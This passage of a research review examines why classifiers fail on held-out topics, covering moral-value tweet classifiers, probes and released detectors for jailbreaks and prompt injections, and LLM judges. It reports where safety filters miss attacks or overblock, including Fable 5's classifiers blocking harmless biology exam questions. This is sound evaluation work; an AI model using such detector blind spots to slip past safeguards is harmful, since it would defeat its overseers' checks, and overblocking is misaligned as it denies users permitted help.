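BERT lost 16 points of micro F1 on the storm tweets in the experiment by Liscio and colleagues, possibly because it relied on protest and election words that are missing from discussions of a hurricane. People may also express care differently in a disaster, by offering shelter or praying for those without power. Less than 30% of the storm tweets are nonmoral, compared with about 52% of the tweets in the other six subsets, so a classifier that learned the higher rate would tend to miss moral content. Some subsets also usually had four readers per tweet instead of three, which affects how easily a label gets enough votes.

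All of these explanations predict that performance will drop on the new event and improve after training on a few hundred of its tweets. BERT could learn new shortcuts from those tweets, new ways of expressing care, the new frequency of each label or the habits of the people who labelled them. Tomea's word lists can't separate these explanations either, because they show which words a classifier uses but not whether it is right to use them. None of these studies had people label the same wording in the context of two different events, which would show whether its moral meaning changes with the topic.

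## Do filters for harmful prompts have the same weakness?

Filters for harmful prompts also do worse on datasets they weren't trained on, and in some tests the drop is far larger than for classifiers of abuse or moral values. A prompt is the text that someone sends to a language model. Developers use filters to catch harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its own rules) and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in an email, web page or other text that an AI system will read).

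Some filters are text classifiers like those in the previous sections. Others are probes, which are small classifiers trained on the internal activations of a language model. As the model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, and a simple probe calculates a weighted sum of them. This takes little extra computation, because the model produces those numbers anyway.

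### Datasets with only one label

Harmful prompts tend to come from lists published by researchers who study attacks, while harmless prompts tend to come from collections of ordinary instructions, questions or emails. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, describes a public collection with 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and 1,094,122 harmless prompts from 14. If a source supplies only one kind of prompt, a classifier can label its prompts correctly just by recognising the source.

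In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this matters. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. For most tests, Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, leaving 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts, five contain only harmless ones, and six contain both. The 11 single-label datasets supply 61% of the prompts.

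A program could classify most of the prompts correctly using only the dataset each came from, and not the text. If it ranked prompts by their dataset's share of malicious ones, its AUC would be about 0.97. If it gave every prompt the more common label in its dataset, its accuracy would be about 90%.

### Seventeen datasets, each held out in turn

Fomin trained probes on four language models and tested them in two ways. The first was five-fold cross-validation, which splits the prompts randomly into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The second held out each dataset in turn and trained on all the others. The table gives the AUC over all the test prompts.

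| Language model | Random split | Held-out dataset | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

All four look nearly perfect on the random split, which hides a large difference between them. An AUC of 0.912 is still far above chance, so the probes learned something that transfers. The held-out figure may also slightly understate the probes' performance, because it combines scores from 17 separately trained probes into one ranking. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even if each ranks its own test prompts well.

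Six of the datasets have an official test set, which allows a comparison of accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. These figures are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
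| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small gaps between them mean little, but the large gaps matter in practice. A probe trained without any Enron emails flagged 17% of them as malicious, compared with fewer than 1% for a probe trained on Enron emails.

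The loss also occurs in datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts, where recognising the dataset doesn't reveal the label. The average gap was 12.5 points across five of the six such datasets. Fomin left out the sixth because 95% of its prompts are malicious. A probe could still learn patterns specific to one mixed dataset, such as a difference in style between its attacks and its harmless prompts. The datasets also cover different kinds of attack, so a probe may be tested on a kind that was rare or absent in its training data.

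Results on a single unseen dataset are hard to predict. On InjecAgent, a dataset of prompt injections in the output of software tools, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the injections without training on the dataset, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

Performance on a held-out dataset drops less when the training data includes a related one, as Black Lives Matter tweets were for the All Lives Matter subset. Two of Fomin's datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of direct requests for harmful help. The probes caught 71.1% of these requests when only one of the two datasets was held out at a time, but 44.6% when both were.

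### Can a probe tell the datasets apart?

Fomin trained another classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, based on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations and 96.6% of the time using the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Random guessing would be right about 5.6% of the time.

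That result, like the word rankings for abuse datasets, shows only that the information is available. An email and an attempt to extract a password look so different that any useful representation of text would separate them. Fomin therefore examined how much the filter's own weights depend on particular datasets.

The measure is called coefficient retention. For feature *j*, it is

*r*ⱼ = minᵢ ( *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ ),

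where *w*ⱼ is the feature's weight in a probe trained on every dataset and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset *i* is left out. The minimum picks the dataset whose removal shrinks the weight most. Here is an invented example with two features and three datasets.

| Feature | Weight, all data | Without Enron | Without AdvBench | Without Mosscap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15 |
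| B | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.35 | 1.45 | 1.35 / 1.5 = 0.90 |

Most of feature A's weight comes from Mosscap, while feature B keeps at least 90% of its weight whichever dataset is left out. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) were for Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, the share is 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

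Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts would have passed a simpler check because they were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin removed the Jayavibhav dataset.

Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut in the sense of the earlier sections. Mosscap accounts for six of the shortcut features and is also the benchmark's main source of attempts to extract a password. A feature that correctly recognised such attempts would lose weight without Mosscap, even though it responds to the malicious content itself.

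Fomin also tested probes that couldn't use the 14 features. Averaged over the mixed datasets, the AUC on held-out data went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap, and suggests that other features make up for the missing ones. But the result would look the same if the 14 features had never mattered much. Seven attempts to repair the probes, which a later section covers, didn't close the gap either.

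### Falls of up to 99 points

Probes trained on fewer datasets can fail almost completely. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained each probe on one harmless dataset, Alpaca, and one malicious one. The probes were more than 98% accurate on further prompts from the same two datasets. The researchers then tested them on Dolly, another set of harmless prompts, and on HarmBench and AdvBench. The table shows the percentage of prompts the probes labelled correctly for three of the seven language models.

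| Language model | Malicious training set | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
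| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

A coin toss would catch half of the harmful requests, so a score near zero means that the probe learned a rule that labels most harmful requests in the new data as harmless. The probe may have learned to separate questions from instructions. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely of instructions, so such a probe would do perfectly on its training datasets and then call nearly all of AdvBench harmless. Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation directly, but it fits the results. Larger language models didn't help, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 8-billion one.

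More varied training data probably helps. Fomin trained a probe on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama, using every dataset in the benchmark except the one being tested, and it flagged 90.8% of the prompts in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. The comparison is loose because the two studies trained their probes differently, and Fomin's training data for each of these two tests included the other list.

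Wang and colleagues also tried Naive Bayes, a simple method that counts words and short phrases. Its accuracy on familiar data ranged from 84% to 100%, and was above 95% in most cases. This shows that the usual test is so easy that it can't distinguish a probe that recognises harm from a program that counts words, though it doesn't prove that the probes rely on vocabulary too.

### How to make a bread

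Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by having GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, replace the dangerous words in each malicious prompt with harmless ones while keeping the prompt's form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original malicious prompts and either Alpaca or Dolly, then tested them on the rewritten prompts. Depending on the model and dataset, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious.

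GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewritten prompts, keeping their harmless meaning but changing their sentence patterns. Most of the false alarms disappeared. The table shows the results for probes trained on Alpaca.

| Language model | Malicious dataset | Harmless rewrites flagged | Paraphrased rewrites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
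| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

Violent words also caused false alarms. The XSTest test set includes harmless questions that contain such words, like how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). The probes flagged between 40% and 80% of these questions.

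These experiments change only the text and keep everything else fixed, so they are stronger evidence than a drop in performance on a new dataset. They show that these probes responded more to the form of a prompt than to its harmfulness. The rewrites are somewhat artificial, though, because GPT-4o was told to use replacements that resemble the original words in sound or form, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Some of the rewritten prompts may be sentences that few users would type.

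Wang and colleagues' experiments don't establish their further claim that superficial pattern learning is inherent to probing. The harmless training examples came only from Alpaca or Dolly, and the training data had no set of harmless prompts written in the same form as the malicious ones. Form and harm therefore went together throughout training, and nothing in the data favored learning one over the other. The result shows what the probe learned from this data, but not whether the activations also contain information about harm that a probe could learn to use.

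There is some reason to think that filters for harmful prompts have the same weakness. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were safe, the models correctly classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. But those datasets don't include the rewrites, which are harder to classify.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions, and the malicious prompts overlapped with their harmless rewrites. Such a plot shows only the directions in which the activations vary most, so it would miss a consistent difference in a direction with less variation. A better test would be to add half of the rewrites to the training data as harmless examples and see whether a new probe could tell the other half from malicious prompts.

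### The text around an attack

Filters that companies have released for general use depend on form in a similar way. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen prompt injection detectors. These detectors usually protect AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email, calendars and banking software. They check what each tool returns before the agent reads it.

Liu took tasks from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each one with no attacker present, so all the tool outputs were harmless. At their default settings, the fifteen detectors flagged from none to over 90% of these outputs. One of them, PIGuard, classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with complete confidence. It flagged 29.5% of the AgentDojo outputs, and because a task involves several outputs, this would have blocked 59.8% of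 the tasks.

Liu then set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts in each test. PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden in emails, tables and answers about code, where it caught 95.1% of attacks, but it caught only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Across all fifteen detectors, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.01, so a detector's rank on one did not predict its rank on the other.

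PIGuard's public training data explains the difference. It includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, whereas 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions appear in it as short standalone prompts. When Liu placed InjecAgent attacks in τ-bench outputs, PIGuard detected 52.1% of those whose instructions were in its training data and 55.8% of those whose instructions were not. Training on an attack's wording gave no advantage when the surrounding text was unfamiliar, though the second figure is rough because only nine instructions were new.

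The results for Horizon-Labs, the detector that did best on both agent benchmarks, support the same explanation. It caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in five of the detector's public training sources, but those sources do contain injections in documents and tool outputs.

PIGuard also used the layout of data records as a shortcut for detecting attacks. AgentDojo's outputs have a field label, such as "message", before each value. When Liu removed only these labels, PIGuard's false alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while the share of attacks it caught barely changed.

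### A threshold set on the wrong prompts

A filter needs a threshold, a score above which it blocks a prompt. Developers choose one by running the filter on harmless prompts and accepting a certain rate of false alarms. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether that rate holds for real users. They set thresholds for 5% false alarms on the Dolly dataset, then applied them to harmless messages that people had sent to a chatbot. One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these messages, depending on the language model whose activations it used.

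The table gives results for a simple probe like Fomin's. The last two columns show the average share of attacks caught across twelve attack types.

| Language model | False alarms on real messages, threshold from Dolly | Attacks caught, threshold from Dolly | Attacks caught, threshold from real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
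| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Setting the threshold on real messages brings false alarms back to about 5%, but the probe then misses many more attacks. Its earlier detection rate was partly due to a threshold that was too low for real users' messages.

Part of the reason is that the probe and MTK are both trained with prompts from Dolly as examples of harmless text. New Dolly prompts therefore get especially low scores, which leads to a low threshold. Messages from real users are less like these examples and score higher, even when they are harmless.

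A high AUC doesn't rule out this problem. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for one type of attack but caught only 0.2% of those attacks when set to flag 5% of harmless messages. The attacks scored higher than most harmless messages, but almost none scored above the cutoff. With false alarms limited to about 1%, no detector that used a model's internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

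Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found the same kind of failure in three released detectors. At thresholds where each detector flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, the three flagged 13%, 19% and 46% of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks.

Biswas also examined calibration error, the average gap between the probability a detector assigns and how often it is right. For one detector, the error was 0.062 over a whole test set but 0.907 on the attacks alone, which means it gave most attacks a near-zero probability of being attacks. The overall error was low because attacks made up only 7% of the texts.

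### Blocking a subject on purpose

Companies sometimes choose to block a whole subject, knowing that most questions about it are harmless. Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, has classifiers that flag requests in certain areas, including biology and cybersecurity. When a request is flagged, a less capable model usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon.

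*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test with no named author, shows how this worked at launch. It gave the model 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
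| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. An older Anthropic model answered all 120 questions, so the blocks came from Fable 5's safeguards and not from the way the test was run. The classifier clearly reacted to the subject of the questions. It blocked virology questions no more often than school biology questions, though the gap between the two could be chance with so few questions.

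This resembles the football problem in abuse detection, except that Anthropic intended it. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block so that they are less likely to miss a dangerous one, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Using the topic this way can be reasonable if a missed attack would be catastrophic and a false alarm only leads to a weaker answer. It still inconveniences people with ordinary questions and makes the model harder to evaluate. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker model.

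In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier by rewriting the rules that define what to block, describing harmless uses in detail, and retraining it on new data produced from those rules. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology queries sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design are still sent to that model. The new data included harmless examples that resemble the dangerous ones. The probes of Wang and colleagues had lacked such examples.

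Anthropic has not published a false-alarm rate for legitimate questions in a sensitive field. The 85% is a relative reduction, and the queries that remain blocked include some that Anthropic means to block. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all users, most of whom may never ask about biology, so the safeguards could still block nearly every biology student. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's September 2026 report on the next version, Fable 5.1, gives only comparisons. Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

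## Does asking a general language model avoid the problem?

Asking a general language model to label texts removes one source of topic confounding, because the model doesn't need training on the labelled collection. In this method, called zero-shot classification, a researcher gives the model a text with the names or definitions of the labels and asks which ones apply. A model that wasn't trained on the labels of the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus can't have learned from them that tweets containing "Sandy" tend to express care.

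A general language model could still learn the link between topic and label in other ways. The corpus has been public since 2020, so the pretraining text of later models may include its tweets and labels. A model could also learn from other pretraining text that people usually discuss hurricanes with compassion and protests with anger. Researchers often put a few labelled examples in the prompt, and those examples can pair a topic with a label just as a training set does.

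In tests so far, prompted models usually score lower than classifiers trained on the same corpus, but results are mixed when the classifiers were trained on other material.

### An early test on three Reddit topics

In *Do Language Models Understand Morality?*, Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì (2024) compared the two approaches on the three subjects of the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus. They prompted a version of GPT-3, and they trained RoBERTa on one subject at a time and tested it on the other two. They also tried a RoBERTa model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using it to check whether a comment implied a sentence such as "This text conveys the moral values of care". The table gives F1, weighted by how common each label is.

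| Method | Everyday life | US politics | French politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, prompted | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Sentence-implication model | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa trained on everyday life | – | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa trained on US politics | 0.71 | – | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa trained on French politics | 0.75 | 0.68 | – |

The classifiers trained on a different subject beat GPT-3 in five of the six comparisons. They had an advantage over GPT-3 because their training and test comments came from the same site and were labelled by the same project. Between two thirds and four fifths of the comments are labelled nonmoral, so a classifier trained on any of the three subjects can learn that this label is common.

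GPT-3's results also varied by subject. Its F1 for care was 0.54 on everyday life, 0.32 on US politics and 0.20 on French politics. The whole decline could be due to care being rarer in the political comments, rather than to GPT-3 being worse at recognizing it there. The label's share fell from 20% to 12% to 8% across the three subjects. A program that assigns a label at random, at the rate it actually occurs, has an expected F1 equal to the label's share, and GPT-3 scored about 2.6 times that figure on each subject.

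### Asking for all the labels at once

*MoVa* made a stronger case for prompting in September 2025. It brings together 13 labelled datasets and three psychological questionnaires, covering four theories of morals and values: Moral Foundations Theory, Schwartz's ten basic human values, a theory that treats morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, and a list of ten common moral rules such as "do not deceive".

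Earlier researchers usually asked about one label per prompt. The *MoVa* prompt lists all five moral foundations and asks for a 1 or a 0 for each. On the Reddit corpus, this raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for purity, probably because moral labels tend to occur together. Asking about one foundation at a time, but giving the model its answers for the other four, produced a similar improvement. Relying on the usual combinations of labels could cause errors on subjects where those combinations don't hold, which the study did not test.

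The main model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. To get an AUC from its yes-or-no answers, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to "1" and "0". Fu and Rizoiu list the results beside those of Mformer, the set of classifiers trained on Twitter, Reddit and news.

| Test data | Prompted GPT-4o-mini | Mformer |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter corpus (Mformer trained on it) | 0.77 | 0.89 |
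| Reddit corpus (Mformer trained on it) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| News (Mformer trained on it) | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Debate arguments | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Descriptions of moral violations | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Rules of thumb about everyday life | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Rules of thumb based on chatbot replies | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Brazilian Instagram comments | 0.78 | 0.62 |

Mformer did better than the prompted model on all three sources it was trained on, but worse on every other dataset. Its training data may not be the only reason it did worse there, because it is also built on a much smaller language model. CHARM, which fine-tunes a larger one, did better than the prompted model on two of the five outside datasets, tied on one and did worse on two.

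A cleaner comparison tests the same model with and without fine-tuning. *MoVa* fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 30,000 texts from Mformer's training data and used the same prompt before and after. Fine-tuning lowered the model's AUC by 0.02 to 0.04 on three of the four outside datasets tested. Training on only 50 or 300 texts often lowered performance too, especially for purity and loyalty. The model therefore learned something that didn't carry over to other datasets, but this could be the topics of the texts, the habits of the people who labelled them, or both.

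A prompt can also include labels that the training corpora lack. Some versions of Moral Foundations Theory add a sixth foundation, liberty/oppression. When the prompt included it, GPT-4o-mini made one error in identifying the liberty cases among the descriptions of moral violations.

### Comparing with classifiers trained elsewhere

Other researchers have concluded that prompting is clearly worse. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) tested several Claude and GPT models against DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on the Twitter and Reddit corpora. They trained DeBERTa on four fifths of a corpus and tested it on the rest. They also trained it on one corpus and tested it on the other. The table shows their F1 scores, averaged over the five foundations. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was among the best of the prompted models.

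| Test corpus | DeBERTa, same corpus | DeBERTa, other corpus | Claude, simple prompt | Claude, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Reddit | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Claude scores far below a classifier trained on the same corpus, which is the gap the paper's title refers to. But someone studying a new event has no such classifier. Claude with the detailed prompt scores only 0.01 below DeBERTa trained on the other platform when both are tested on Twitter, and 0.03 below it on Reddit.

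Even that difference may be overstated. DeBERTa's recall and its rate of missed cases should add up to 100%, but in the published results they don't, so the two figures must come from different cut-offs. Its F1 may be calculated at the most favourable cut-off. Claude gave only yes-or-no answers, so the researchers couldn't adjust its cut-off in the same way. They also pooled the seven Twitter events, so we can't tell whether the prompted models were more consistent from one event to another.

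Fu and Rizoiu compared prompted and fine-tuned models on detecting hate speech in tweets in four languages. GPT-4o-mini had an AUC of 0.61, against 0.71 for a fine-tuned Llama model and 0.79 for CHARM. Both fine-tuned models had trained on other tweets from the same dataset, so this comparison also favours them.

### How much the wording matters

A prompted model's results can depend heavily on how the researcher phrases the question. Fomin mainly tested probes on held-out datasets, but also asked Llama-3.1-8B directly whether each of 10,054 prompts was an attack. The prompts came from three datasets of prompt injections and three of harmless text.

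| Prompt to the judge | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions hidden injections by name | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Adds three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Gives the model the role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The last version's large apparent improvement is less convincing when its false alarms are separated by source. It flagged 40.6% of the harmless instructions in a dataset called OpenOrca and 91.1% of the harmless emails in the BIPIA benchmark. Since it caught 93% of attacks overall, it may hardly have distinguished emails with an attack from emails without one. The judge's behavior resembles that of the classifier that flagged tweets about football, although Fomin hadn't trained the judge on any of these datasets.

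Prompting worked better for direct requests for harmful help. With the basic question, the judge caught 85.8% of them, compared with 69.7% for a probe that had not been trained on the dataset being tested. It also flagged fewer harmless prompts across the whole benchmark (4.4% compared with 6.8%). Llama-3.1-8B presumably learned to recognize harmful requests during its safety training, whereas a hidden injection may be dangerous only because of where it appears.

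*MoVa* found that wording had almost no effect. No AUC changed by more than 0.01 when the prompt asked whether a foundation "is relevant in" the text instead of whether the text "involves" it. But this rewording is a much smaller edit than giving the model a new role. AUC also does not depend on the cut-off, so it can miss a change in how often the model answers yes, which may be the main effect of a new prompt.

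Skórski and Landowska's results fit that explanation. With their detailed prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 found 94.5% of the tweets with any moral content, up from 84.8%, but it also marked 60% of the nonmoral tweets as moral, up from 33%. F1 rose only from 0.88 to 0.90. A researcher using this model to estimate what share of the discussion of an event is moral would get very different answers from the two prompts.

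### Examples in the prompt and exposure in pretraining

Labelled examples in a prompt can bring the confounding back on a small scale. One optional version of the *MoVa* prompt includes five. The first is a tweet with the hashtag #AllLivesMatter about Sandra Bland, a Black woman who died in a Texas jail in 2015, and the second condemns people for looting from and scamming Hurricane Sandy victims. Both have the care label. The prompt includes no tweet about either event without that label, so the model could take the events themselves as a sign of care.

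The examples did not significantly improve overall scores, but one can't tell from those scores whether the labels shifted for those two events. The recommended version of the prompt leaves the examples out. Fomin's three examples, however, raised detection from 11% to 46%, so leaving examples out can lower detection.

Pretraining exposure is harder to check, because companies rarely publish their training data. *MoVa* addresses it only with a guess that models were trained on less text about the cooperation theory than about Moral Foundations Theory. The paper's scores hint that GPT-4o-mini had not memorised the labels of the Twitter corpus, since memorisation should have produced an AUC above the reported 0.77.

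The score of 0.96 on descriptions of moral violations is more suspect. Psychologists published those descriptions in 2015, along with the foundation each one violates, and the model may have been trained on them. They also wrote each description to violate a single foundation as clearly as possible, which would make the task easy even for a model that had not been trained on the answers. Testing the model on new descriptions written by the same rules would help distinguish the two explanations.

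### Moral words without a moral claim

Prompted models can also rely on words that often accompany a label. Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, studied German texts in which a writer uses a moral value to support a demand, such as calling for an end to meat-eating because animals suffer. They searched seven kinds of text, from court reports to parliamentary debates, for about 3,000 words associated with morality. Every passage they collected therefore contains such a word, but most, such as a description of a research project on child poverty, make no moral demand.

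Five language models, each given seven prompts, labelled 59% of 150 sampled passages as moralizing. The experts labelled 38% on average, and student assistants less than a quarter. Many of the models' false alarms were passages that used words such as "duty" or "responsibility" neutrally or in a quotation. Adding ten examples to the prompt reduced missed cases but caused more false alarms.

Skórski and Landowska found the opposite tendency, with prompted models missing much of the moral content. Different definitions probably explain this. Skórski and Landowska counted a foundation as present if even one reader had marked it, whereas Becker and colleagues required a demand as well as a value. A language model's default definition of moral content seems to lie between these two, and a short definition in the prompt doesn't fully replace it.

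### Value entanglement

A judge can also confuse the quality it is supposed to rate with another. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested this with 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated across the 68 sentences (a correlation of 0.05).

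In several open models, the grammar and moral ratings were clearly correlated (0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B). The error was in the grammar ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of a sentence about paying for clean water in drought-stricken villages at 9.29. Its moral ratings correlated closely with human ones (0.97) and hardly at all with the sentences' actual grammar (0.05). The closed models didn't show this effect.

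A second test kept the same actions but added an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. The models had to rate economic value, and this time some closed models failed too. Moral and economic ratings correlated at 0.46 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.73 for Qwen2.5 7B. Again, the influence ran mainly from moral content to economic ratings. In the three models that Cho and colleagues analysed in detail, the object's price had no significant effect on the moral ratings.

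These results are mildly reassuring for anyone who uses such models to rate morality, since bad grammar and expensive watches barely affected those ratings. They are less reassuring for other labels, because a model asked to rate how rude or how well argued a post is might partly rate how moral it finds the content. A watch is also a weak test of topic because, unlike a protest or a hurricane, it has no strong association with any moral value.

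### An experiment that would settle it

The same design could test for topic confounding directly. Researchers would write sentences that make a moral claim, such as "People lost their homes and nobody in charge is helping them", and place each one in four posts, about a hurricane, a protest, an election and a football match. They would do the same with nonmoral sentences. If a model gave the same sentence a higher score for care in the hurricane post, the topic would have caused the difference, because nothing else had changed.

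People would also have to label every version, because the same words may have a different moral meaning after a storm than during a protest. If the model's scores shifted in a way the human labels didn't, that would be evidence of confounding. Giving the same posts to a classifier trained on the Twitter corpus would show whether prompting reduces the problem or only replaces one set of associations with another.

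None of the comparisons described here kept the harm while changing the topic. Wang and colleagues came closest when they rewrote "bomb" as "bread", but this removed the harm.

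## What does a drop on a held-out topic prove?

A lower score on a held-out topic shows that something differs between the two tests, but it doesn't prove that the classifier relied on topic. At least six things can cause the drop, and several often change at once when researchers move to a new event or dataset.

| Possible cause | Example | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier relies on topic | It treats "Sandy" as a sign of care | Scores within each topic, and pairs of texts that differ only in topic |
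| The base rate differs | Half the old posts are positive, but only 5% of the new ones | Scores recalculated at the same base rate |
| The labels differ | One team labelled rudeness, another sexism | One team relabels samples from both datasets under one guideline |
| The platform or style differs | Wikipedia comments and tweets | A new topic on the same platform |
| People express the concept differently | Safety means seat belts in one debate and masks in another | People label the same sentences in both contexts |
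| The threshold is in the wrong place | All scores are lower on the new topic | AUC, or recall after resetting the threshold |

Statisticians classify such changes by which probabilities change. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) defines label shift as a change in the base rate while the texts within each class look the same as before. In concept shift, according to Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025) in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, the same text becomes more or less likely to receive a label. Stricter annotators and a real change in moral meaning both count as concept shift, so identifying concept shift doesn't show which of them occurred.

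*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides a drop into two parts by comparing error rates on inputs that are common in both domains. Any difference on these inputs comes from a change in the labels, and the rest of the drop comes from a change in the inputs. In the paper's example, a model predicts employment from demographic data in West Virginia and Maryland, which have many similar residents. The method is harder to apply to tweets about a storm and a protest, because few tweets about one resemble tweets about the other.

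### Compared with what?

Some topics are harder than others even for a classifier trained on them. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, give the example of a model that scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on a new one. If a model trained on the new domain would score only 80 there, then 10 of the 15 lost points come from the new domain being harder. They call the 15 points the source drop and the remaining 5 the target drop:

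source drop = target drop + (source score − target score),

where the source and target scores are those of models trained and tested on the same domain. In a study of more than 14,000 domain shifts, they found that a harder domain often explained a large source drop.

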